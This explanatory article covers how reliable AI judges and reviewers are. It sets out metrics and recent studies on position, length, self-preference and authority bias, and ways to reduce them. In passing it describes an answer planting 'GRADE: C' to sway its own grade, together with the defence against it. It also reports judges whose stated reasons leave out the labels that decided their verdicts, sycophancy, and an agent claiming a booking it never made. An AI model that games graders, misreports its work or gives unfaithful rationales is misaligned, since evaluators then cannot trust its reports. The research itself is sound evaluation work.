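# How reliable are AI systems as auditors and reviewers, and where does their bias come from?

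## What an AI judge does and how its errors are measured

An AI judge is a language model asked to score a piece of work, compare it with another, or pass or fail it. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. An AI reviewer is a language model that writes a critique of a paper, code change or other document. People used to do both jobs, and the main reason for giving them to AI is cost. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot may have tens of thousands of answers to grade, and expert graders are slow and expensive.

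A verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge based it on the work. An examiner who gives an essay a B may have read it closely, or may have seen the name at the top and guessed. The same is true of a language model. Experiments can distinguish the two cases, but they need to define "reliable", which can mean that a judge gives the same verdict on the same work each time, that it ignores what it should ignore, or that it is right.

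### How a language model becomes a judge

A developer can train a model specifically for judging, or can use a general-purpose model unchanged and give it a prompt, the text that a model receives before it responds. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), takes the second approach, which UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes. The software fills in a template with the original question, the answer under test, a criterion and some instructions. For a question about the capital of France, the criterion might be that the answer should name Paris. The instructions are to reason first and finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. Ordinary code then finds the last such line in the output and records the letter. The reasons that the model writes before the letter are called its rationale. They are often worth reading, but nothing in this set-up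 guarantees that they produced the letter.

The model receives the criterion, the instructions and the work as one continuous text, so an answer that contains the words "GRADE: C" could in principle influence its own grade. Inspect guards against this by putting a random code on the markers around each field. It generates the code only after the answer has been written, so the answer can't contain a forged marker. If the judge's output contains no readable grade, UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* leaves the answer unscored rather than counting it as a failure.

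A longer criterion is a rubric, a list of what good work must do. Vague rubrics lead to inconsistent verdicts, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One remedy is to break the rubric into yes-or-no checks, but requiring a report to pass every check can reject many good reports. If there are ten checks and each independently fails 5% of good reports by mistake, only about 60% of good reports (0.95 to the tenth power) pass all ten. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which gives this arithmetic, adds that no single check looks wrong on inspection.

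An AI judge can give a score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the model rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The judge can also choose between two answers, using almost the same prompt as for a single answer. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), the only difference is an extra slot for the second answer. Or the judge can give a pass or a fail, as in the Paris example.

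These forms are not interchangeable. A choice needs a second answer, which some open-ended tasks don't supply (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*). A choice also doesn't show how good the winner is, since both answers may be poor.

A pass mark turns a score into a pass or a fail. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a feature that the company is retiring, includes a judge that compares an answer with a reference answer. The judge gives 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a similar meaning and 0 otherwise, and the pass mark is 0.5. Raising the pass mark to 0.6 would fail every answer that is only similar in meaning, even though the scores would stay the same.

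All of these judges only read, but a tool-using judge can also run code, query data or open files to check the work. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking program may end by reporting that it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. A judge that reads only the closing message may well pass the program, whereas a judge with access to the database can check for the reservation. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, describe the assumption that a judge that gathers its own evidence will base its verdict on that evidence. This needs to be tested separately from whether the judge can gather the evidence.

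### Consistent, unbiased and right

An AI judge can be perfectly consistent and show no sign of bias, yet always be wrong on a certain kind of question. For example, a judge whose underlying model gets decimals wrong might have to choose between two answers to the question of which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. It would pick the answer that says 0.11 in a hundred trials out of a hundred, even if the order of the answers were swapped or one of them were signed with a professor's name.

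*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the example of a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first. This judge is also perfectly consistent, but it has the maximum possible position bias (favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt). If the better answer comes first in half of the comparisons, the judge is right half the time, which is no better than chance.

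A judge can also be inconsistent without being biased. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so a judge may grade the same borderline answer differently from one run to the next. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but, as UK AISI cautions, does not always remove it.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give the distinction between error and bias a mathematical form. Write Q for how well the work does its task, Z for features of the work that have nothing to do with the task (length, tone, a signature), and C for the surrounding context, such as a remark that most people prefer the second answer. An ideal verdict depends on Q alone:

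verdict = f(Q)

An actual verdict may depend on all three:

verdict = f(Q, Z, C)

The judge has a bias if changing Z or C systematically changes the verdict while Q stays fixed. It makes an error, in their terms, if it misestimates Q because it lacks knowledge or reasoning. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) similarly describes a biased judge as one whose verdict shifts in a systematic direction under irrelevant changes that would not affect a robust judge's verdict.

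The distinction matters because the faults need different fixes. A more capable model may stop getting decimals wrong but still favour the first answer.

The faults also need different tests. Repeating a question exposes only inconsistency, while changing an irrelevant detail exposes bias. Catching the judge that gets decimals wrong requires ground truth, which is the correct verdict established independently of the judge. Ground truth may come from running a program's tests, from human experts, or from flaws that researchers planted in the work. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that no statistic can separate a judge's mistakes from the peculiarities of the work it marked if the only data are that judge's verdicts from one prompt, without correct answers for comparison.

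### Measuring how often a judge is right

A judge that passes or fails work can make two kinds of error, rejecting sound work and accepting flawed work, so its reliability is measured with two rates. The true positive rate is the share of sound work that the judge accepts. If it passes 90 of 100 sound reports, the rate is 90%. The true negative rate is the share of flawed work that it rejects. If the same judge fails 70 of 100 flawed reports, the rate is 70%. Medicine calls these rates sensitivity and specificity. Some researchers report the error rates instead, which for this judge are a false-reject rate of 10% and a false-accept rate of 30%.

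A judge can easily score well on either the true positive rate or the true negative rate alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that marks every answer correct, and so gives every system full marks. Its true positive rate is 100%, but its true negative rate is zero.

The opposite fault, rejecting good work, is harder to spot because people often build test sets for judges by planting defects, so most items are flawed. On a set that is 90% flawed, a judge that fails everything is 90% accurate, even though it rejects every piece of good work. Asgari and colleagues therefore report the two rates instead of accuracy.

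The two rates also determine how far a judge distorts the scores it hands out. If a share *t* of a system's answers is truly correct, the share that the judge passes will be, on average:

pass rate = (true positive rate × *t*) + ((1 − true negative rate) × (1 − *t*))

The judge with rates of 90% and 70% gives a system that is right half the time a score of 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%. It gives a system that is right 90% of the time a score of 0.81 + 0.03, or 84%. It scores the weak system too high and the strong one too low, so a real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. Anyone who knows the two rates can use the formula to estimate the true score from the judge's score.

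### Measuring consistency and bias

Test-retest reliability is how often a judge repeats its verdict on the same case. If 94 of 100 verdicts are the same on a second run, it is 94%. A good judge needs high reliability, but high reliability is little evidence that the verdicts are correct, since a judge that always picks the first answer would score 100%.

To look for bias, researchers use a counterfactual pair, two versions of a case that differ only in a detail that should not affect the verdict. One version of an essay might carry a professor's signature and the other a student's. If the verdict differs in 12 of 100 such pairs, the flip rate is 12%. Writing a fair pair takes discipline. The checklist in *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for fairness, requires that one variable change while everything else stays identical to the byte, and that each version read naturally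 on its own. (The term has another use. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation* the two versions differ in a way that does change the right verdict.)

Even a well-made pair can mislead, because changing the signature also changes the words in the prompt, and a language model may react to almost any change of words. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Compared to What?* that flips should be compared with a baseline, such as the number caused by a harmless rewording. If rewording one sentence of the essay flips 11 verdicts in 100, the 12 flips that followed the change of signature are no evidence of deference to professors.

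The flip rate counts every change of verdict, including changes from wrong to right. The harmful flip rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong when a cue is added. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 cases. Someone adds a note that an expert has already rejected the work, and 8 of those 80 verdicts become wrong. The harmful flip rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. It excludes the 20 cases that the judge had wrong from the start, so that lack of ability isn't mistaken for susceptibility to the cue. Zhou and colleagues use the same measure under the name Bias Sensitivity Rate.

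Accuracy can stay the same despite this kind of damage. If the same note also corrects 8 of the 20 wrong verdicts, the judge is right on 80 cases both before and after the note.

A judge with a test-retest reliability of 94% also changes 6 verdicts in 100 by chance, without any cue. Brown and colleagues reduce this noise by running each case three times with the cue and three times without, then comparing the majority verdicts.

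### Agreement beyond chance: Cohen's kappa

For many kinds of work the nearest thing to ground truth is a human rater's opinion, and the obvious measure is how often the judge agrees with it. But two raters who both pick answer A most of the time will agree often even if neither has read anything. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

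A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 comparisons, and each picks answer A 70% of the time. If they chose independently, both would pick A in 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the comparisons, and both would pick B in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

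So 80% agreement puts these raters about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For the same 80%, kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the choices are. If each rater had picked A half the time, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. If each had picked A 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

Kappa measures agreement between two raters, so it reflects accuracy only if one of them is right. Two AI judges that make the same mistakes with decimals can reach a kappa of 1.

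### Where the bias comes from

Bias can enter a judge through its training data, its developers' incentives or the prompt. In human writing, length, polish and famous names often go along with good work, so a model that learns from that writing can come to treat them as signs of quality in themselves. A company that trains its model to give answers people like can end up with a model that tends to tell people what they seem to want to hear, which is called sycophancy. Whoever writes the prompt can also influence the verdict by mentioning an expert's opinion, or just by how they word the question.

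The routes often work together, since a remark about an expert can change a verdict only if training has made the model responsive to such remarks. A counterfactual pair can show that the remark changed the verdict, but finding out why the model responds to such remarks takes other evidence, usually about how the developer trained it.

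## Grading chatbot answers: order, length and a model's preference for its own work

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer, so ordinary code can't grade the replies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could grade them instead of people.

The MT-Bench test set has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Every question has a follow-up. For example, a model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes, and GPT-4 judged the same answers.

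When GPT-4 and a human both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans. These figures are the source of the claim that AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. Agreement was about 70% when the two models that wrote the answers were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was much stronger.

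The human votes were not a fully stable ground truth. When a grader disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the grader GPT-4's judgment. Graders called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

In the same paper, Zheng and colleagues named three biases. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent on 24% and favoured the first answer on 75%.

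The second was verbosity bias, or favouring an answer because it is longer. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and lengthened each one, without adding information, by putting a reworded copy of the list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time.

The third bias, which Zheng and colleagues called self-enhancement bias, is now usually called self-preference. A model with this bias favours its own output, or that of related models, more than the quality warrants. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the bias was real.

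### Twenty-one judges tested again in 2026

Norman and colleagues ran a much larger test in March and April 2026, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, along with two newer benchmarks (standard test sets). JudgeBench has 350 items in subjects such as maths and coding, each labelled to show which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. All judges ran at temperature zero. The researchers switched off or reduced the written reasoning that some newer models produce before answering, so those models might do better or worse in normal use.

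On MT-Bench, every judge's Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement with human graders. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, agreed with the humans 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.511.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench allows three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie). But that accounts for only a small part of it:

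(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.77

The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure of 85% agreement on MT-Bench covers only comparisons in which the human picked a winner, whereas kappa, as the paper describes it, covers all three verdicts, including ties. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 when they included ties. RewardBench has no ties, and its average gap was only about 10 points, roughly what the correction for chance alone would produce.

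The ranking of the judges also depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. That is a drop of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th on MT-Bench to 5th on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the only judges in the top four on all three benchmarks.

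One reason for the reshuffling is that the judges' scores on MT-Bench are so close together. Their kappas all lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. Three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) scored almost the same on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) but improved with each generation on JudgeBench (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606).

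The benchmarks also measure different abilities. MT-Bench measures how well a judge's preferences match those of human graders, while JudgeBench measures whether it can tell which answer is correct. Llama 3.3 70B was good at matching human preferences, but on JudgeBench it agreed with the correct label only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Swapping the order

Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y and picks X, which comes first. The tester then swaps them and asks again. If the judge now picks Y, it has chosen the first answer both times, and since the answers themselves haven't changed, their order must have decided at least one of the verdicts (or chance did, if the judge is inconsistent). Here is how a made-up judge might do on ten pairs, each shown in both orders:

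| What the judge picks | Pairs | Picks of the first-listed answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer both times | 6 | 6 of 12 |
| Whichever answer comes first | 3 | 6 of 6 |
| Whichever answer comes second | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Total | 10 | 12 of 20 |

The verdict flips in 4 of the 10 pairs, a flip rate of 40%. The judge picks the first-listed answer 60% of the time, against 50% for an unbiased judge, so its position bias is 0.10. If two of the flipped pairs had gone to the first-listed answer and two to the second, the position bias would be zero, but order would still have decided four pairs and the flip rate would still be 40%.

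Norman and colleagues measured position bias in the same way, as the distance from 50%. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Qwen also had the highest test-retest reliability of any judge, at 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A judge can be both reliable and biased because a fixed habit of picking one position produces consistent answers.

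The position-bias figures seem inconsistent with the flip rates, though. A judge that always names a winner can't have a position bias above half its flip rate, so Qwen's 18.9% flip rate on MT-Bench would cap its bias at about 0.095, which is below the reported figure. Ties may explain the discrepancy, since a judge that often declares a tie picks the first answer less than half the time even if it has no bias. The flip rates are easier to interpret and support the same conclusion. On JudgeBench, Qwen's reliability was 0.979, yet it changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs when the order of the answers changed.

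The typical judge flipped on about 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on only about 2% of JudgeBench pairs, a lower rate than on MT-Bench. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges and found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the two answers, and only weakly on the length of the text. That fits the idea that order decides a verdict when the judge finds little else to separate the answers.

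### Length and layout

In the 2026 audit, Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They suggest that newer models have largely lost the bias, but caution that they used only one prompt and one measure.

Length bias seems to depend heavily on how it is measured. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026; a different paper with the same main title) tested five of the same models on purpose-built pairs of answers. In 50 of the pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and with no new facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, although its correlation in the audit was 0.001. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash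 +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer slightly more often, at −0.12.

A correlation across thousands of ordinary answers can hide a length preference because those answers differ in many other ways. Soumik's pairs test for the preference more directly, since length is almost the only difference within each pair, but there are few pairs and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all the padding. The judges also responded to content. When the shorter answer was a complete answer cut off partway, all five preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time.

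Layout had a larger effect than length. Soumik gave the judges the same content as plain prose and in Markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same kind of scale, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown only 57% of the time on average, whereas every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, so readability may not fully explain the judges' preference.

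### How much models prefer their own work

The largest recent figure for self-preference is 73.3 percentage points, for the most biased of four language models tested in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026). In 8,000 blind comparisons, the models judged definitions from five established English dictionaries and from the same four models. They chose the first definition 65.7% of the time. The four judges often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.357.

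The comparisons were blind, so a famous dictionary's name can't have influenced the verdicts, but the definitions may still have differed in quality. If a strong model picks its own answer over a weaker model's 80% of the time, and its answer is better 80% of the time, it may have no bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviews several attempts to separate bias from differences in quality. In one, Chen, Wei and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and found that strong judges' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, because those answers were right.

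In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the problem by comparing only answers of equal quality. Twenty models each answered 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

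Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. A verdict counted as a firm choice only if the model picked the same answer both times. For comparison, the researchers measured how often the model firmly chose a given answer when both answers came from other models. The bias is the difference between the two rates:

self-preference = rate of firmly choosing its own answer − rate of firmly choosing a given answer by another model

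LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, so it was biased against its own answers by 22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

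Models that judged accurately were not always neutral. Thirteen of the 20 models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the gap in quality was large. Of those 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and only three fell in between.

A weakness of the method is that its standard of quality is the opinion of two AI judges, whose scores agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66). However, three human experts agreed with the method's grouping of the answers on 79.8% of a set of deliberately hard cases.

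The second weakness is that subtracting the baseline does not remove every general preference for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. In the baseline, each of the other models' answers is the "given" one in turn, so preferences for and against them average out. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will choose its own more often than the baseline, even if it would treat an equally long answer from any other model the same way. The score therefore measures whether a model favours answers like its own, which may or may not be because they are its own.

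Another approach is to hold the answer fixed and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. The study reports that every judge placed its own answer higher than the outsiders did. Yang and colleagues found more mixed results, and the different tasks, models and measures may all have contributed to the difference.

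### Recognition or familiarity

Self-preference has two main explanations. A model might favour its own writing because it recognises it, or because it favours any writing that resembles what it would have produced.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested the first explanation using summaries of news articles written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. They showed each model pairs of summaries and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

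One experiment tested for self-preference without deciding which summary was better. For example, GPT-4 might prefer its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with a score of 70%, while GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's with a score of 60%. If both models judged only quality, and judged it well, the two scores would add up to 100%. They added up to more than 100% for every pair of models in the experiment.

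The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time. The better a version of a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fit the same trend.

This correlation is suggestive, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that the extra training had made the models write better summaries. When they attached false authorship labels to the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own, but only on one of the two sets of articles. Llama 2 showed no clear change.

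A model may also identify text as its own because it prefers that text. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) finds that stronger models are better at identifying their own text, partly because models tend to claim whatever text they consider better. A strong model that does this will often be right, since its text is often the better one, and its preference will then wrongly seem to result from recognising its own work.

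For the second explanation, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) argues that AI judges in effect treat predictable text as good text. A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is, so it can also measure how predictable other text is. Its own writing is predictable to it, and so is the writing of related models. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) in which judges gave higher scores to more predictable text no matter who had written it. On this account, a model can favour its own writing without identifying it as its own.

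If familiarity is the cause, models with similar training should prefer similar text, including each other's. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found such a pattern. The study paired human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films with descriptions of the same items by five language models, then had the same five models choose from each pair. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time. Human judges chose them 36% of the time, so it's hard to argue that the AI-written descriptions were simply better, at least for human customers.

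Żatuchin reanalysed these results to see whether each model had an additional preference for its own writing. The analysis splits the share of choices that went to the AI-written text into parts:

share = average + appeal of the writer + leaning of the judge + own-model premium

The appeal of the writer is how much all five judges like one model's descriptions, and the leaning of the judge is how much one judge likes AI-written text in general. The own-model premium applies only when the judge and the writer are the same model. Over 21,828 choices, Żatuchin estimated the premium at 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would almost certainly have revealed a premium of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. Even so, any such premium is small beside the 41 to 59 points that separated the models from the human judges on GPT-4's product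 descriptions. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.)

The results for related models are less clear. In this experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company, showed no particular preference for each other's text. But Żatuchin cites other studies that found preferences of roughly 3 to 12 points for models of the same family.

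If familiar style causes self-preference, removing style should remove the preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested this by having ten models choose sets of story constraints from a shared list and then judge each other's choices. The choices still differed from model to model, but they contained none of the models' own prose. Self-preference disappeared, and after adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, a slight preference for other models' choices remained. Labelling a choice as the judge's own still raised its score, even when the label was false. So familiarity probably explains most self-preference in blind tests, but a judge's belief that the work is its own can have a separate effect.

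### Remedies and what they cost

Hiding the models' names does little if a model prefers its own answers because their style is familiar. In the medical study, revealing the names reduced self-preference by about 8%, and removing the rubric didn't weaken it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends using one model, or one family of models, only for judging, so that it never grades its own answers. Some bias may still remain, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

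The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and declare a tie if the verdicts disagree. This doubles the number of model calls and can make the judge less accurate. Soumik tested order-swapping on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The combined method in the table swaps the order and also has the judge score five criteria and reason step by step. The figures are the percentage of verdicts that matched the human or correct label.

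| Judge | MT-Bench: plain prompt | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: plain prompt | LLMBar: swap | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |

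On MT-Bench, where human graders often vote for a tie, swapping the order of the answers helped a little. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong, so recording one whenever the two verdicts disagreed meant discarding a correct verdict, and GPT-4o lost 11 points. Step-by-step reasoning without the swap was safer. It raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 74% to 87% on LLMBar and lowered no judge's score there. It also weakened the preference for Markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No method Soumik tried reduced verbosity bias in every model.

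Step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to reduce self-preference, and Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes made the bias slightly worse. They had more success with a prompt that makes the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on most of these criteria is chosen. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models, and by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat. The judges remained about as good at spotting a clearly better answer, so the main drawback was the extra computation.

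A statistical correction can also adjust the verdicts afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, worked with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns a series of wins and losses into a score. After each comparison, each model's rating changes according to a formula:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how much a single comparison counts. K is normally fixed, but in UDA a small neural network sets it separately for each comparison and replaces the 1 or 0 with a number in between. The network's inputs include how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can give less weight to a verdict that looks like self-preference. Zhang and colleagues trained the network without human labels, by rewarding it for bringing ten judges closer to their average judgment.

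Before the correction, judges rated their own answers anywhere from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. On 100 new questions, the average correlation between the judges' ratings and human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The researchers warn that the most accurate judges may become slightly less accurate, because the method pulls their ratings towards the others'. Averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave a higher correlation, 0.89, but that means paying for all ten.

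Training judges to agree with each other can also make their ratings match human ratings less well. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the ten judges agreed more closely than under the full method, but their average correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

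## Telling a judge who wrote the work or what an expert thought of it

Authority bias occurs when a judge changes its verdict because of a credential, a source or an expert's opinion rather than evidence. Researchers test for it with counterfactual pairs, which present the same work and differ only in the label or note about it.

### The same answers under different labels

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the better text in each pair and give a short reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The prompt gave each text an invented label attributing it to a human author, a human expert in the field, a language model or an unknown source. In a second series, the labels dated the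 texts to 2025 or 1950. The researchers then swapped the two labels without moving the texts and compared how often the judge picked the first text.

For example, GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 62% of the time when it was labelled "expert" and the second "unknown". With the labels swapped, it picked the same answers 44% of the time, a shift of 18 points. The table gives the shift towards the first-named label, in percentage points.

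| Labels | GPT-4o, factual | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, factual | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | – | – | – |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| New over old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

The order of preference is expert, human, language model, unknown, but some steps are better supported than others. With 100 pairs, a shift of 4 points is a net change of only four verdicts, so the small shifts are meaningful mainly because they are all in the same direction. The evidence for ranking "expert" first comes from one model and one set of questions, and no test compared "expert" directly with "human".

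A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), used six judges and added labels for the supposed author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. Its GPT-4o figures are nearly all the same as before, so the new evidence comes mainly from the other models. On the stories, the preference for the label "human" over "language model" ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Labelling one author educated and the other uneducated shifted GPT-4o's judgments of the stories by only 8 points, but Claude 3 Haiku's by 65 and Qwen3 235B's by 74. Gender and ethnicity labels produced small shifts in both directions.

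All ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* also gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's, by raising the first score, lowering the second, or both.

### Reasons that leave out the label

In the 2025 experiment, not one rationale mentioned a label. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

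In the 2026 follow-up, the judges again rarely mentioned sources, which appeared in at most 2% of any judge's rationales. But Gemma and Qwen often mentioned other labels when they judged factual answers. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and education in 58%, and Qwen did so in 57% and 76%. The date labels still moved Gemma's verdicts by 37 points. Gemma and Qwen also mentioned ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their rationales, although it moved their verdicts by only 0 and 3 points. So whether a rationale mentions a factor doesn't show whether that factor affected the verdict.

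The order of writing may be part of the explanation. The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, and a language model writes its output from beginning to end, so the reason could only justify a choice already made. Prompts that ask for reasoning first, as Inspect's does, at least allow the reasoning to influence the grade.

A judge can also easily find something true to say in favour of either answer. Suppose it picks answer A when A carries the "expert" label, and praises its detail. When the labels are swapped, it picks answer B and praises its clarity. Both remarks may be accurate, so someone who reads only one of the rationales will see nothing wrong with it, and can't tell without the swap that the judge chose according to the label.

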